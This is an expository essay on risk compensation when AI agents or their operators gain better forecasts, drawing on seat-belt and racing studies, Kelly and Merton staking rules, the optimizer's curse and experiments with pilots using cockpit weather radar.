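# Risk compensation when AI agents or their operators gain better forecasts

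## What risk compensation is, and how a forecast differs from a seat belt

Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer or seems safer. Most examples involve cars. Drivers with anti-lock brakes, for instance, tend to follow the car in front more closely, which reduces the safety benefit of the brakes. The extra risk may offset some or all of the safety gain, or exceed it.

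Better prediction might cause the same response. Suppose a haulage firm uses an AI agent, a system that chooses and carries out actions itself, to send trucks over a mountain pass, and the firm then buys a better storm forecast. A forecast here is any prediction of what will follow from an action or event, whether a person, a model or the agent makes it. The agent can now keep trucks at home on days when it would have lost them. It can also send a whole convoy on a day that looks clear, where it used to send one truck. Or the operator, meaning the people who run the agent and decide how far to trust it, may raise the limit on convoy size after a good month. Total losses might fall or rise, and the rare terrible days might get worse even if ordinary days improve.

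Economists often call risk compensation the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, whose 1975 study of American car safety rules made the idea famous. In 1982 Gerald Wilde of Queen's University in Canada proposed a stronger claim, risk homeostasis, which holds that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they return to it. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) explains that the target depends on the benefits and drawbacks people see in safe and unsafe behaviour. On this theory, a safety device that doesn't change those benefits and drawbacks should leave the death rate about the same.

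A ratio distinguishes risk compensation from risk homeostasis. Let E be the fall in harm that would follow if nobody changed their behaviour, and A the fall that actually follows. The offset is 1 − A/E. At 0, nobody has responded. At 0.3, bolder behaviour has cancelled 30 percent of the expected fall in harm. Homeostasis predicts an offset of 1. Above 1, the measure has increased harm, and below 0, people have become more careful. Leonard Evans, a traffic safety researcher, argues on the site Science Serving Society for the more neutral phrase "human behavior feedback", partly because "risk compensation" suggests a narrower range of responses than researchers have found.

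### The evidence from roads and racetracks

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required cars to have seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels (Fraser Institute, *Regulation*, 2023). Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would be 20 percent higher without such features, so the features should have cut deaths by about a sixth.

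Peltzman tested this with national figures over time. He related the highway death rate to economic and other variables, estimated what the rate would have been without the rules, and compared that estimate with the actual rate. He found no benefit and concluded that the offset was "virtually complete". Somewhat fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and non-fatal accidents became more common. Drivers would produce that pattern if they responded to the extra protection by driving faster or harder, but Peltzman inferred this from the accident figures and did not observe drivers directly. In a longer version published the same December, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he was more guarded about behaviour and claimed only that the evidence fitted some increase in risk-taking.

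Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had combined death rates that should have been kept separate and had used poor proxies for some variables. After changing these, Robertson found that regulation had reduced deaths, and saw no sign of riskier driving. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, reran Peltzman's basic model on a richer data set and found little or no offset. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), Peltzman calls his seat belt research "a primitive piece of work" that he would send back to an undergraduate. He still defends the theory and says the remaining dispute is about how large the response is in each case.

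A much stronger test became possible when American states passed seat belt laws in different years. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) used data on belt use and deaths in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Seat belts don't protect pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, so if belts make drivers careless, deaths among these groups should rise as belt use rises.

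The effect of seat belts is hard to measure because people buckle up more where the roads are dangerous. In Cohen and Einav's simplest regression, states with more belt use had more deaths inside cars. When they compared each state with itself over time, deaths inside cars fell as belt use rose. The estimated benefit roughly doubled when they counted only the part of belt use that seat belt laws had produced. Deaths outside cars did not change significantly as belt use rose.

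They estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the government's estimate was 5,536. By the ratio above, that is an offset of 46 to 73 percent. But deaths outside cars had not risen, which counts against careless driving as the reason for the gap. The gap also has a simpler explanation that involves no change in driving. Cautious people are more likely to obey a belt law and probably crash less to begin with, so belting them saves fewer lives than belting average drivers would. A result below the engineers' estimate is therefore weak evidence of compensation by itself.

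The result has held up fairly well. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced it and extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9 percent fewer deaths among occupants. Most of the paper's estimates show no clear effect on deaths among people outside cars. A few show an increase, mainly those that weight states by population and look at states that moved from a weaker law to a stricter one, so a modest offset remains possible.

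Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, explain why such questions stay open for decades. Police reports cover only trips that ended in a crash, so researchers who rely on them miss the crashes that a device or a careful driver prevented. Simulators and test tracks remove the danger, and with it the reason to trade safety against speed. State totals like those Cohen and Einav used avoid both problems, but researchers can use them to answer a question only when a law or rule happens to change in a useful way.

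Risk compensation is easier to see in racing, where officials postpone races in rain, nobody drives drunk, and crashes are hard to miss. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, studied two decades of NASCAR, the American stock car series, and found that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, but injuries still fell. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied the rule requiring drivers to wear a restraint that limits the pull on the head and neck in a crash. Serious driver injuries almost disappeared, while accidents per race went up. ABC News' *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR* reports about 3,000 crashes over five years with no deaths in competition. At the American highway rate of five deaths per 1,000 crashes, that many crashes would have killed 15 people.

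By contrast, *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, which is a full offset. The offset among racers is probably near the upper end of what to expect, since their job is to go faster.

Offsets look common but usually partial. Where researchers find one, it generally cancels less than half of the direct gain. The evidence fits risk homeostasis poorly, because American road deaths per head fell by more than half between the 1960s and 2012, which should not have happened if the population had a fixed target for risk.

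### Protection and prediction

All of these devices reduce the damage once something has gone wrong, at every speed and on every road. A seat belt gives a driver no reason to drive differently from one day to the next. If the driver responds to the belt at all, the response is to drive a bit faster in general.

A forecast changes the driver's knowledge of when a crash is likely, but not the damage a crash does. In the truck example, with invented numbers, suppose storms hit the pass on 10 days in 100 and destroy every truck caught there. The forecast predicts 9 of the 10 storms and never raises a false alarm. Before the firm bought it, the chance of a storm was 10 percent every day. Now it is 100 percent on the 9 days with a warning and 1 in 91 on the rest. The average over all 100 days is still 10 percent, because a forecast has no effect on the weather. The forecast therefore gives the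 agent a reason to be more cautious on days with a warning and bolder on the others.

Suppose the agent sends no trucks on days with a warning. The outcome then depends on the stake, which is how much the firm could lose if the forecast is wrong. Here the stake is the number of trucks in the convoy.

| Policy over 100 days | Trips | Trucks lost per trip | Total trucks lost | Worst single day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
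| No forecast, 1 truck a day | 100 | 10% | 10 | 1 |
| Forecast, 1 truck on clear days | 91 | 1.1% | 1 | 1 |
| Forecast, 5 trucks on clear days | 455 | 1.1% | 5 | 5 |
| Forecast, 12 trucks on clear days | 1,092 | 1.1% | 12 | 12 |

The loss columns measure different things, and people who disagree about whether a forecast "made things safer" are often looking at different columns. Harm per action, here trucks lost per trip, falls by about nine tenths whatever convoy size the agent chooses. Total harm falls with a convoy of five, stays the same with ten, and rises with twelve. The worst single loss rises as soon as the agent sends a second truck. It is part of what analysts call tail risk, the chance and size of rare, very large losses, which an average does not show.

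Road statistics contain a mild version of the same split. Cohen and Einav's figures show that American road deaths per mile fell between 1983 and 1997, while total deaths stayed roughly flat because people drove more miles. Those two trends alone are not enough to tell whether people drove more because the roads were safer.

Another difference seems to me more worrying for rare disasters. A seat belt protects its wearer during the crash, but a forecast that misses a storm gives no protection in that storm, and it has just encouraged the agent to put the most at risk by sending its largest convoy.

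A forecast is more like driving skill than like a seat belt. Evans, again on Science Serving Society, describes driving as a "self-paced" task, meaning that drivers choose how hard to make it. More skilled drivers tend to drive faster and overtake in heavier traffic, whereas the same skill would make them safer if the difficulty were fixed. An agent that picks its own tasks is much more like these drivers than an agent whose operator fixes the size of its tasks, and so their difficulty.

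### Reading a forecast correctly, and overrating it

Sending twelve trucks can be a sound decision. If the freight on 91 trips is worth more than one truck, the bigger convoys are profitable on average, and the firm may accept more wrecks in exchange for much more business. The economist David Henderson makes this point about cars at Econlib. For someone who judges the danger correctly, driving faster is a benefit because it saves time, and counting only deaths and injuries misses that benefit. He also gives the reverse example, of slowing down when the danger rises. When his daughter wanted to unbuckle on the highway to reach a book in the back, he let her, but slowed from 65 or 70 miles an hour to 55 while she did it. Philip Trammell's model of an AI company choosing how capable a system to release also has a decision-maker who judges the danger correctly.

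An operator can read a forecast correctly and still make a harmful choice. It may consider only its own losses, as a belted driver may consider only the danger to people inside the car. And if losing twelve trucks in one day would bankrupt the firm, a good average result is not enough, which is why investors and gamblers have rules for how much to stake at given odds.

Overrating the forecast is a different failure, and even a small error can greatly distort the operator's view of the risk. Suppose the operator believes that the forecast catches 99 storms in 100, when it really catches 90. The operator then puts the chance of a storm on a day forecast as clear at about 1 in 900, when it is really 1 in 91. That underestimates the danger tenfold on the days when the big convoys go out. This is an error of calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the forecaster is right.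 Honest accuracy figures would help this operator, but restraining one who already knows the odds and accepts them takes a limit on convoy size or making the operator pay for damage to other people.

Experience sometimes corrects the error. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, road deaths dropped markedly, then returned to their old trend after about 18 months. In *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, a debate between Wilde, Robertson and Pless, Wilde explains such episodes as drivers being extra careful until they found the roads less dangerous than they had feared. Ordinary driving corrected those drivers fairly quickly, but overrating a forecast is harder to unlearn when its failures are rare. The trucking firm should see a missed storm within a few months. If a storm struck on only one in ten thousand of the days forecast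 as clear, the firm, with about 330 such days a year, would wait some 30 years on average for the first failure, and each year without one would look like a reason to send more trucks.

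## The arithmetic of staking more on a better forecast

The trucking firm had to decide how many trucks to send on a clear day. Statisticians, gamblers and investors have formulas for such decisions, and most of these formulas call for a larger stake when the forecast improves. The stake can grow so much that the worst losses get larger, even when the forecast really is better and the decision-maker reads it correctly.

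### What better information guarantees

Blackwell proved that a more informative signal, correctly read, never lowers the decider's own expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes to the decider, weighted by their probabilities. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) defines one signal as more informative than another if, in every decision problem, it allows any pattern of expected losses that the other allows. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives an equivalent test, which is whether the worse signal could be produced by adding random noise to the better one. The trucking firm could ignore its storm warnings and send one truck every day as before, so the warnings can't lower its expected utility unless it misuses them.

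The theorem concerns what the decider can achieve by its own measure of loss, and leaves out other people's losses. If wrecked trucks spilled fuel into a town's drinking water, the twelve-truck convoys might make the firm much richer while the town suffered a fifth more spills.

The theorem also puts no limit on the worst loss, which rose from one truck to twelve in the truck example. Blackwell showed that a very cautious decider, one who minimizes the worst expected loss across all possible states of the world, also does no worse with the better signal. So a firm with a better forecast can always be as cautious as before, but a firm that cares about average profit doesn't have to be.

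Reading a forecast correctly is demanding, and overreacting to one can be worse than not having it. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, gives an example in which acting gains 20 if conditions are good and loses 30 if they are bad, so acting is worthwhile on average only when the chance of good conditions is above 60 percent. The decider starts at 50 percent and receives a signal that either proves conditions bad or raises the chance of good ones to about 56 percent. Someone who reads the signal correctly never acts and ends with zero, the same as without it. Someone who overreacts and takes 56 percent for 62.5 acts on every favourable signal and loses about 1.9 on average each time they act. For anyone who overreacts, and for any size of loss, there is some decision in which the signal leaves them worse off by at least that much than having no signal.

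Underreaction is a milder fault. Whitmeyer explains that people who move only part of the way from their old belief to the correct new one never do worse than with no information, though they can do worse than with less information. A decider who moves halfway and faces the same payoffs earns 5 on average with a coarse signal that either rules out good conditions or raises their chance to 75 percent. If a finer signal splits the good news into chances of 62.5 and 87.5 percent, the average falls to about 4.6, because the decider now wrongly ignores the milder good news.

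Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) point out in *Value of Partial Information* that Blackwell's theorem also assumes the decider knows the information structure, meaning how often each signal occurs with each state of the world. An operator with a new forecasting system usually has only a short record of hits and misses and has to guess the rest.

### Kelly's rule for repeated bets

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), John Kelly of Bell Labs asked how much a gambler should bet on inside information. He imagined a private wire that carries the results of baseball games while bets are still open at even money. If the wire is never wrong, the gambler should bet everything every time. If it is sometimes wrong, betting everything still gives the highest average wealth, but a gambler who keeps doing it will certainly go broke, because one wrong message loses everything.

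The alternative is to bet a fixed fraction f of current wealth. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. If p is the chance of winning, long-run growth per bet is

G = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

where ln is the natural logarithm, so a G of 0.02 means growth of about 2 percent a bet. Growth is highest at f = 2p − 1. This is the Kelly rule for an even-money bet, and 2p − 1 is also the bettor's edge, the average profit per dollar staked.

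Suppose a bettor's forecasts improve from 55 to 60 percent correct. The last column shows what $100 becomes after 100 bets if the bettor wins exactly the expected number.

| True chance of winning | Believed chance | Stake | Growth per bet | $100 after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 10% | +0.5% | $165 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 20% | +2.0% | $749 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 50% | −3.4% | $3 |

The bettor in the last row has a better forecast than the one in the first row but ends up nearly broke, because they mistook a 5-point improvement for a 20-point one. Even if they had believed the chance was only about 0.68, they would have done no better than before the improvement, and at just under 0.70 their growth would have stopped.

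"Worse off" here refers to growth, and so to the typical bettor's result, which is very different from the average across bettors. Staking 50 percent with a true chance of 0.60 earns 10 percent a bet on average, so average wealth after 100 bets is nearly 14,000 times the starting sum. A tiny number of extremely lucky bettors hold almost all of that money. An operator who judges policies only by average outcome would prefer the 50 percent stake and would almost always regret it.

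Edward Thorp's *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (2006) gives an approximation for small edges. A bettor who stakes c times the Kelly stake, the amount that maximizes long-run growth, gets c(2 − c) times the maximum growth rate. Half the Kelly stake keeps three quarters of that growth, twice the stake gives none, and three times the stake shrinks the bankroll at three times the maximum growth rate. For example, a bettor with a 53 percent chance of winning an even-money bet should stake 6 percent of the bankroll, and growth falls to zero at a stake of about 12 percent.

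The approximation also gives the point at which overrating the edge cancels an improvement. The best possible growth rises with the square of the edge, so if the true edge rises by a factor k, the bettor is worse off than before once the stake is more than 1 + √(1 − 1/k²) times the right one. That multiple is about 1.9 when the edge doubles and about 1.4 when it rises by a tenth. Small improvements are therefore the easiest to cancel this way, and they are probably the most common.

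Even the bettor who reads the forecast correctly loses more in a bad run than before. With the new forecast, the chance that five given bets all lose falls from 1.8 percent to 1.0 percent, but such a run costs 67 percent of wealth instead of 41 percent.

The rule depends on wealth compounding from one bet to the next. Kelly's counterexample is a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week to bet and doesn't let him reinvest his winnings. He should bet the whole dollar every time, because a loss doesn't reduce what he can bet the next week. An operator whose losses someone else covers is in much the same position and has less reason to hold anything back.

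### Merton's rule for investments

Investors face a similar choice, except that the outcome is a range of returns and not a win or a loss. The economist Robert Merton worked out how much of their wealth they should put in a risky asset when the rest earns a safe return. The rule that grew out of Merton (1969), in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty*, is

holding = m / (g × s²)

Here m is the return the investor expects above the safe rate, s is the asset's volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly return), and g is risk aversion, which is higher for more cautious investors. When g = 1, the formula is close to the Kelly rule, which the investment firm Elm Wealth (2017) describes as a special case of Merton's rule.

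The expected extra return m is hard to estimate, and the share of wealth to invest depends heavily on it. The lecture notes *Portfolio Choice with CRRA Utility (Merton-Samuelson)* use a volatility s of 20 percent and a risk aversion of 2. If m is 8 percent, the investor should put all of their wealth in stocks. If m is 3 percent, which some researchers find more plausible, the share is 37.5 percent. The share is proportional to m and inversely proportional to the square of s, so a better forecast of the asset's movements that halves s would quadruple the share, while doubling m would only double it.

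Suppose m = 4 percent, g = 2, and a new model explains enough of the asset's movements to cut the unexplained volatility from 20 to 10 percent.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained volatility | 20% | 10% |
| Holding, as a multiple of wealth | 0.5 | 2 |
| Volatility of the whole portfolio | 10% | 20% |
| Wealth lost if the asset falls 30% | 15% | 60% |

To hold investments worth twice their wealth, investors must borrow an amount equal to that wealth. Their leverage, the ratio of what they hold to their own capital, is then 2, and it multiplies losses as well as gains. Portfolio volatility doubles from 10 to 20 percent, whereas it would have halved to 5 percent if they had kept the old holding. If volatility is treated as the harm, the offset is 3.

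This is sensible given what the investor believes. In Merton's framework, the chance to hold the asset is worth as much as a guaranteed extra 1 percent a year with the old model and 4 percent with the new one. But if the unexplained volatility had really fallen only to 15 percent while the investor believed it had fallen to 10, holding twice their wealth in the asset would be as bad as giving up a guaranteed 1 percent a year. The investor would have been better off with the old model, or with no risky asset.

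The new model makes the 30 percent fall seem nearly impossible. If yearly returns followed a bell curve, a return 30 percent below the safe rate would occur about once in 22 years at a volatility of 20 percent, and about once in 3,000 years at 10 percent. An investor who trusts the second figure has little reason to plan for the fall. But the accuracy of that figure depends on very rare events, about which a model fitted to ordinary years has the least evidence. A model can become much better at tracking ordinary movements without becoming any better at forecasting rare ones.

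Thorp applied the same kind of formula to shares in Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway and got an ideal holding of 6.2 times wealth. He advised against it because prices can jump before an investor has time to sell. In the crash of October 1987, the main American share index fell 23 percent in one day. An investor with a leverage of 6.2 would lose more than they own in a fall like that. Even at a leverage of 2, the investor would lose 46 percent, and their leverage would rise to 2.85 when selling is hardest.

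All this holds m fixed, a simplification that suits an investor who has a better model than everybody else. If everybody gets the model, the asset looks safer to all of them, they bid up its price, and the extra return shrinks. If investors as a group must still hold half their wealth in the asset, m must fall to 1 percent, and then the 30 percent fall costs 15 percent of wealth, as before. According to *Bayesian Resolution of an Information Paradox in the Theory of Investment*, incoming buyers can even prefer a less informed market, because the lower price of a riskier asset more than makes up for its risk. A private forecast is therefore more likely than a public one to produce oversized positions, at least when prices can adjust. Truck convoys have no comparable price to limit the risks they take.

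### A fixed tolerance for disaster

Many operators decide what chance of disaster they can accept and do as much as that allows, rather than maximising anything. Suppose a warehouse stores containers of a chemical, each container has a 1 in 100,000 chance of catching fire in a year, and any fire burns down the whole warehouse. An operator who accepts a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 can store 100 containers. Better sensors then predict half the fires in time to prevent them. This halves each container's chance of fire, so the operator stores 200.

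Fires are now exactly as frequent as before, but each destroys twice as much, so the average yearly loss of containers has doubled. Measured by the number of fires, this is risk homeostasis with an offset of 1. No psychological target for risk is needed here, because the operator wrote the target down. The doubled loss depends on the assumption that one fire burns everything. If each fire destroyed only its own container, the doubled store would lose no more containers a year than the original one.

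Rules of this form are common. Banks limit their value at risk, the loss that a model predicts will be exceeded on only a given small share of days, and researchers train some AI agents under cost limits.

The Kelly rule also implies a fixed tolerance for loss. Thorp shows that a bettor who stakes the full Kelly amount has a chance of about x of ever falling to a fraction x of starting wealth, however large the edge. The chance of losing half at some point is therefore about one half, whether the chance of winning each bet is 55 or 60 percent. A better forecast makes the bettor richer sooner but doesn't make this loss less likely. Doubling the edge also makes the same swings happen in roughly a quarter as many bets, so the chance of a large loss in the next hundred bets can go up.

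### The optimizer's curse

So far the decider has had one bet or one asset, but an agent often estimates the value of many possible plans and picks the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen plan will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. This happens because picking the highest estimate favors plans whose value was overestimated as well as plans that are good.

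*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Let C be the option the decider picks because it has the highest estimate, and let B be the option that is truly best. C's estimate is at least as high as B's, and its true value is no higher than B's, so C's overestimate is at least as large as B's. B's overestimate averages zero, so C's averages zero or more.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, all the options have the same value and the forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average overestimate of the chosen option is 0.56 with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. The same calculation gives 3.24 for 1,000 options. The overestimate is proportional to the size of the error, so a forecaster who halves the error but searches 1,000 options overestimates by 1.62 on average, slightly more than the 1.54 for ten options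 with the original error. This is a realistic scenario because an AI agent can score a thousand plans in the time a person takes to score a few.

An overestimate like this directly increases the stake. Suppose ten even-money bets all have a true winning chance of 0.55, and the bettor estimates each with an error of 3 points. The best-looking one will seem to have a chance of about 0.596, so the bettor stakes 19 percent of the bankroll instead of 10, and growth falls from 0.5 percent a bet to less than 0.1. If the error is only 1.5 points but there are 1,000 bets to choose from, growth is even closer to zero. Choosing the best-looking bet is enough to cause this loss, even when nobody has misjudged the forecaster's average accuracy.

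The overestimate is largest when the options are equally good. When their true values differ, the decider is more likely to pick a good one, and the overestimate shrinks, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixes a simulation error that a reader, Tim Nieman, spotted. With three options spaced one standard deviation of error apart, it gives an average overestimate of 0.54, where the original paper gave 0.22.

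Real differences between the options can also reverse the comparison between the two searches. Suppose the true values vary with a standard deviation of 1. Picking the best of ten with an error of 1 gives, on average, an overestimate of 1.09 and an option truly worth 1.09. Picking the best of 1,000 with the error halved gives an overestimate of 0.72 and an option worth 2.9. The wider search with the better forecast now has both the smaller overestimate and the better option. So the curse is worst when the options are nearly alike, such as a thousand small variations on one plan.

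Errors that all the options share, such as one wrong figure for the amount of oil in a field, don't favour any option, so they reduce the curse, though they can still make every plan fail together. When some estimates are more uncertain than others, the uncertain ones are more likely to rank highest. titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you* gives the example of a charity programme that looks better than its rival just because its estimate is more uncertain. An agent that always picks the highest estimate will likewise tend to choose the plans it understands least.

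The remedy is to mix each estimate with a prior, a reasonable guess about what such options are usually worth, before comparing them. If true values average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimation error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the decider should multiply every estimate by 0.8. Smith and Winkler show that ranking options by these adjusted values removes the curse. Ben-Haim raises the practical objection that somebody has to supply the probabilities, and a decider in unfamiliar territory may not have them.

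### Partial stakes and what they cost

Thorp's own, cruder defence is to stake less than the formula gives, usually between half the Kelly amount and all of it. Half-Kelly keeps about three quarters of the growth and cuts the chance of ever losing half one's starting wealth from 1 in 2 to 1 in 8. In a 1994 test of a sports betting system, he used conservative estimates because he thought overbetting does more damage than underbetting. The test made $123,000 on a $50,000 bankroll over 101 days of betting.

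Staking half the Kelly amount would have helped the bettor who mistook a 60 percent chance for a 75 percent one. The stake would have been 25 percent of the bankroll instead of 50, and growth would have been +1.9 percent a bet instead of −3.4, close to the 2.0 percent earned by a bettor who knew the true chance. But half-Kelly slows growth for bettors whose forecasts are right. When the true and believed chances are both 60 percent, it gives 1.5 percent a bet, and after 100 bets the typical bettor who started with $100 has $450 instead of the $749 that full Kelly would give.

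Uncertainty about a forecast is, by itself, a weak reason to stake less. Growth is linear in p, so for a single bet, a chance that is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7 calls for the same stake as a chance known to be 0.6. In simulations for *Why fractional Kelly?*, Downey found that only extreme uncertainty changed the best stake much. Thorp's case for staking less rests, according to Downey, on a general tendency to overestimate one's chances. Thorp lists several sources of that tendency in markets: some winning systems are accidents of the data, the rules change, and a system that works attracts other people's money until it stops working.

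*Never Go Full Kelly* derives partial stakes differently, by averaging the bettor's own probability with the one implied by the market's odds. If a bettor believes 0.60, the market's even odds imply 0.50, and the bettor weights the two equally, the result is 0.55 and a stake of 10 percent, which is half-Kelly. The size of the discount then depends on how much the other side of the bet knows. A trucking firm has no market in storms, so it would have to choose its discount some other way.

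Partial stakes lower risk, but the risk still rises as the forecast improves. A half-Kelly bettor whose edge doubles still doubles the stake, and the chance of ever losing half the bankroll stays at about 1 in 8. An investor who holds half of what Merton's rule gives would still go from having a quarter of their wealth in the risky asset to having all of it there, and a 30 percent fall in the asset would take 30 percent of their wealth instead of 7.5 percent.

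A fixed cap on the stake does stop it, but the share of the improvement given up varies a great deal. The bettor who keeps staking 10 percent when the chance rises from 0.55 to 0.60 gets growth of 1.5 percent, which is two thirds of the available improvement. The investor who keeps holding half their wealth when volatility falls to 10 percent gets the equivalent of 1.75 percent a year, up from 1 percent, when 4 percent was available, so they get only a quarter of the improvement. In return, the cap keeps their loss in the 30 percent fall at 15 percent of their wealth.

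## Pilots with sharper weather radar images

The pilot of a small plane must choose how close to fly to a thunderstorm, a choice much like the trucking firm's. The closer the pilot flies, the less room there is if the storm moves or isn't quite where the pilot thinks. Turbulence, hail and sudden shifts of wind can break up a light aircraft, so the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advises pilots to stay at least 20 nautical miles (37 km) from severe storms.

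Since the early 2000s, pilots of small planes have been able to view radar images of storms while flying. A pilot can use such an image to stay farther from a storm, or to find a gap and fly through it.

### What the image shows

NEXRAD, short for next-generation radar, is a network of more than 150 American weather radars that measure how strongly rain and hail reflect a radar beam. Cockpit displays show the measurements as square cells on a map, typically green for light rain, yellow for medium and red for heavy.

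Some of the danger doesn't appear on the map. *The Effect of Ownship Information and NexRad Resolution on Pilot Decision Making* (Novacek, Burgess and colleagues, 2001) warns against a simple rule of keeping out of the red, because turbulence, shifting winds and poor visibility can extend beyond the heavy rain.

The image is also always out of date. Beringer and Ball (2004), in *The Effects of NEXRAD Graphical Data Resolution and Direct Weather Viewing*, explain that the data reach the cockpit at least 6 or 7 minutes after the radar scan and stay on the screen until the next image arrives, so a pilot may be acting on a picture 12 to 14 minutes old. Knecht (2019), in *Exploring General Aviation Pilots’ Response to Graphical Presentation of Probabilistic Weather*, puts the typical delay at 10 to 15 minutes. In 14 minutes, a storm moving at 30 knots travels 7 nautical miles, about a third of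 the recommended margin. If the display also marks the aircraft's position, it shows the plane's current position next to an old position of the storm.

The image shows where the storm was, so the pilot has to guess where it has gone since. A sharper image gives the pilot a better starting point for that guess but doesn't make the storm's movement any easier to predict. The delay matters little in what researchers call strategic use, when a pilot plans a wide detour, but a great deal in tactical use, when the pilot weaves between storm cells.

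### A storm over Albuquerque

Beringer and Ball of the FAA had 32 pilots, with 40 to 20,000 hours of flight experience, fly a simulated trip from Santa Rosa, New Mexico, to Albuquerque. Heavy rain moved into the area during the flight, and each pilot had to decide whether to continue or divert to another airport. They could see the weather through the windscreen, and they did not have to reach Albuquerque. Eight pilots had a map without radar, and three other groups of eight had radar images with cells 8, 4 or 2 km wide.

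| Radar image | Diverted | Came within 20 miles of the storm | Came within 10 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| 8 km cells | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| 4 km cells | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 2 km cells | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The coarsest image made pilots more careful than no image. All eight diverted, and none came within 15 miles of the visible rain. Pilots with sharper images were less careful. Most still diverted, but half went within 10 miles of the storm, about the same share as among pilots with no radar image.

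The 2 km group also took significantly longer to decide than the 4 km group. More of them tried to slip between the storm cells and land, and they put off the decision, hoping the weather would change. Pilots without an image decided late too. Compared with them, the 2 km group was more likely to turn away in the end, but no quicker to do so and no less likely to fly close to the storms first.

These groups are small. The difference in closest approach was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). If the images had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least this large about one time in eight. The diversion counts are even weaker evidence. If three of the 16 pilots in the no-image and 8 km groups would have pressed on whatever their screens showed, chance alone would put all three in the same group one time in five. The decision times don't fit a steady effect of sharpness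 either, because the 4 km group decided sooner than the 8 km group, which Beringer and Ball could not explain.

After the flight, the pilots looked at slides of a similar approach at all three cell sizes and said when they would divert. Those who had flown with radar chose to divert later as the slides got sharper. This is better evidence about the effect of sharpness because every pilot judged all three versions, but the pilots weren't flying when they made these choices.

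The coarse image also exaggerated the weather. The software gave each large cell the colour of the heaviest rain anywhere inside it, so one red square 2 km wide could turn an 8 km block red, an area 16 times as large. Pilots may have stayed away because the storm looked bigger rather than because they were less sure where it was. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Under the first explanation, pilots can fly closer to storms without feeling bolder. A sharper image draws the edge of the red more tightly around the storm, so a pilot who always keeps the same distance from that edge ends up closer to the storm itself. The same mechanism applies to the warehouse operator who adds stock until the fire risk reaches a fixed limit. The 8 km display had, in effect, a safety margin that the 2 km display removed.

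### Flying without a view

Beringer and Ball's pilots often reported relying on what they could see outside. But in two NASA-funded experiments, the simulated visibility was essentially zero for nearly the whole flight. Yuchnovicz, Novacek and colleagues (2001), in *Use of a Data-Linked Weather Information Display and Effects on Pilot Navigation*, compared pilots with and without a radar display, after matching the groups on weather knowledge and attitude to risk. Novacek and colleagues then repeated the flight with 24 new pilots, whose displays all marked the aircraft's own position. Half the pilots had radar images with 4 km cells and half had 8 km cells.

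The pilots had to deliver urgent medicine to Wallops Island, Virginia, and collect more in Richmond on the way, with storms near both legs of the route. At Richmond, the researchers scored a decision as good if the pilot gave up the approach early enough to stay at least 5 miles from hazardous weather. On the way to Wallops Island, a good decision meant staying at least 10 miles away.

| Display | Good decisions at Richmond | Good decisions on the way to Wallops |
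|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| 4 km cells, own position not marked | 6 of 13 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 km cells, own position marked | 5 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 8 km cells, own position marked | 9 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The Wallops leg is the strongest experimental evidence that a weather image can make pilots less safe. Eleven of the 12 pilots without the display kept their distance from the weather, compared with five of the 12 who had it. Marking the aircraft's position made the display easier to use but did not improve decisions. Coarser cells may have helped at Richmond, but the evidence is weak (p just under 0.10), and each 8 km cell again took the colour of the heaviest rain inside it.

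Part of the trouble was that pilots misjudged the situation. Many had difficulty telling how far they were from the storms, and as a group they tended to agree that the display showed the weather in real time. In the second experiment, 16 of the 24 pilots recognised that they had to divert around a wall of storms on the direct route to Wallops, but only 10 of the 24 stayed far enough away. Ten of the 14 who came too close were following a detour they had planned themselves.

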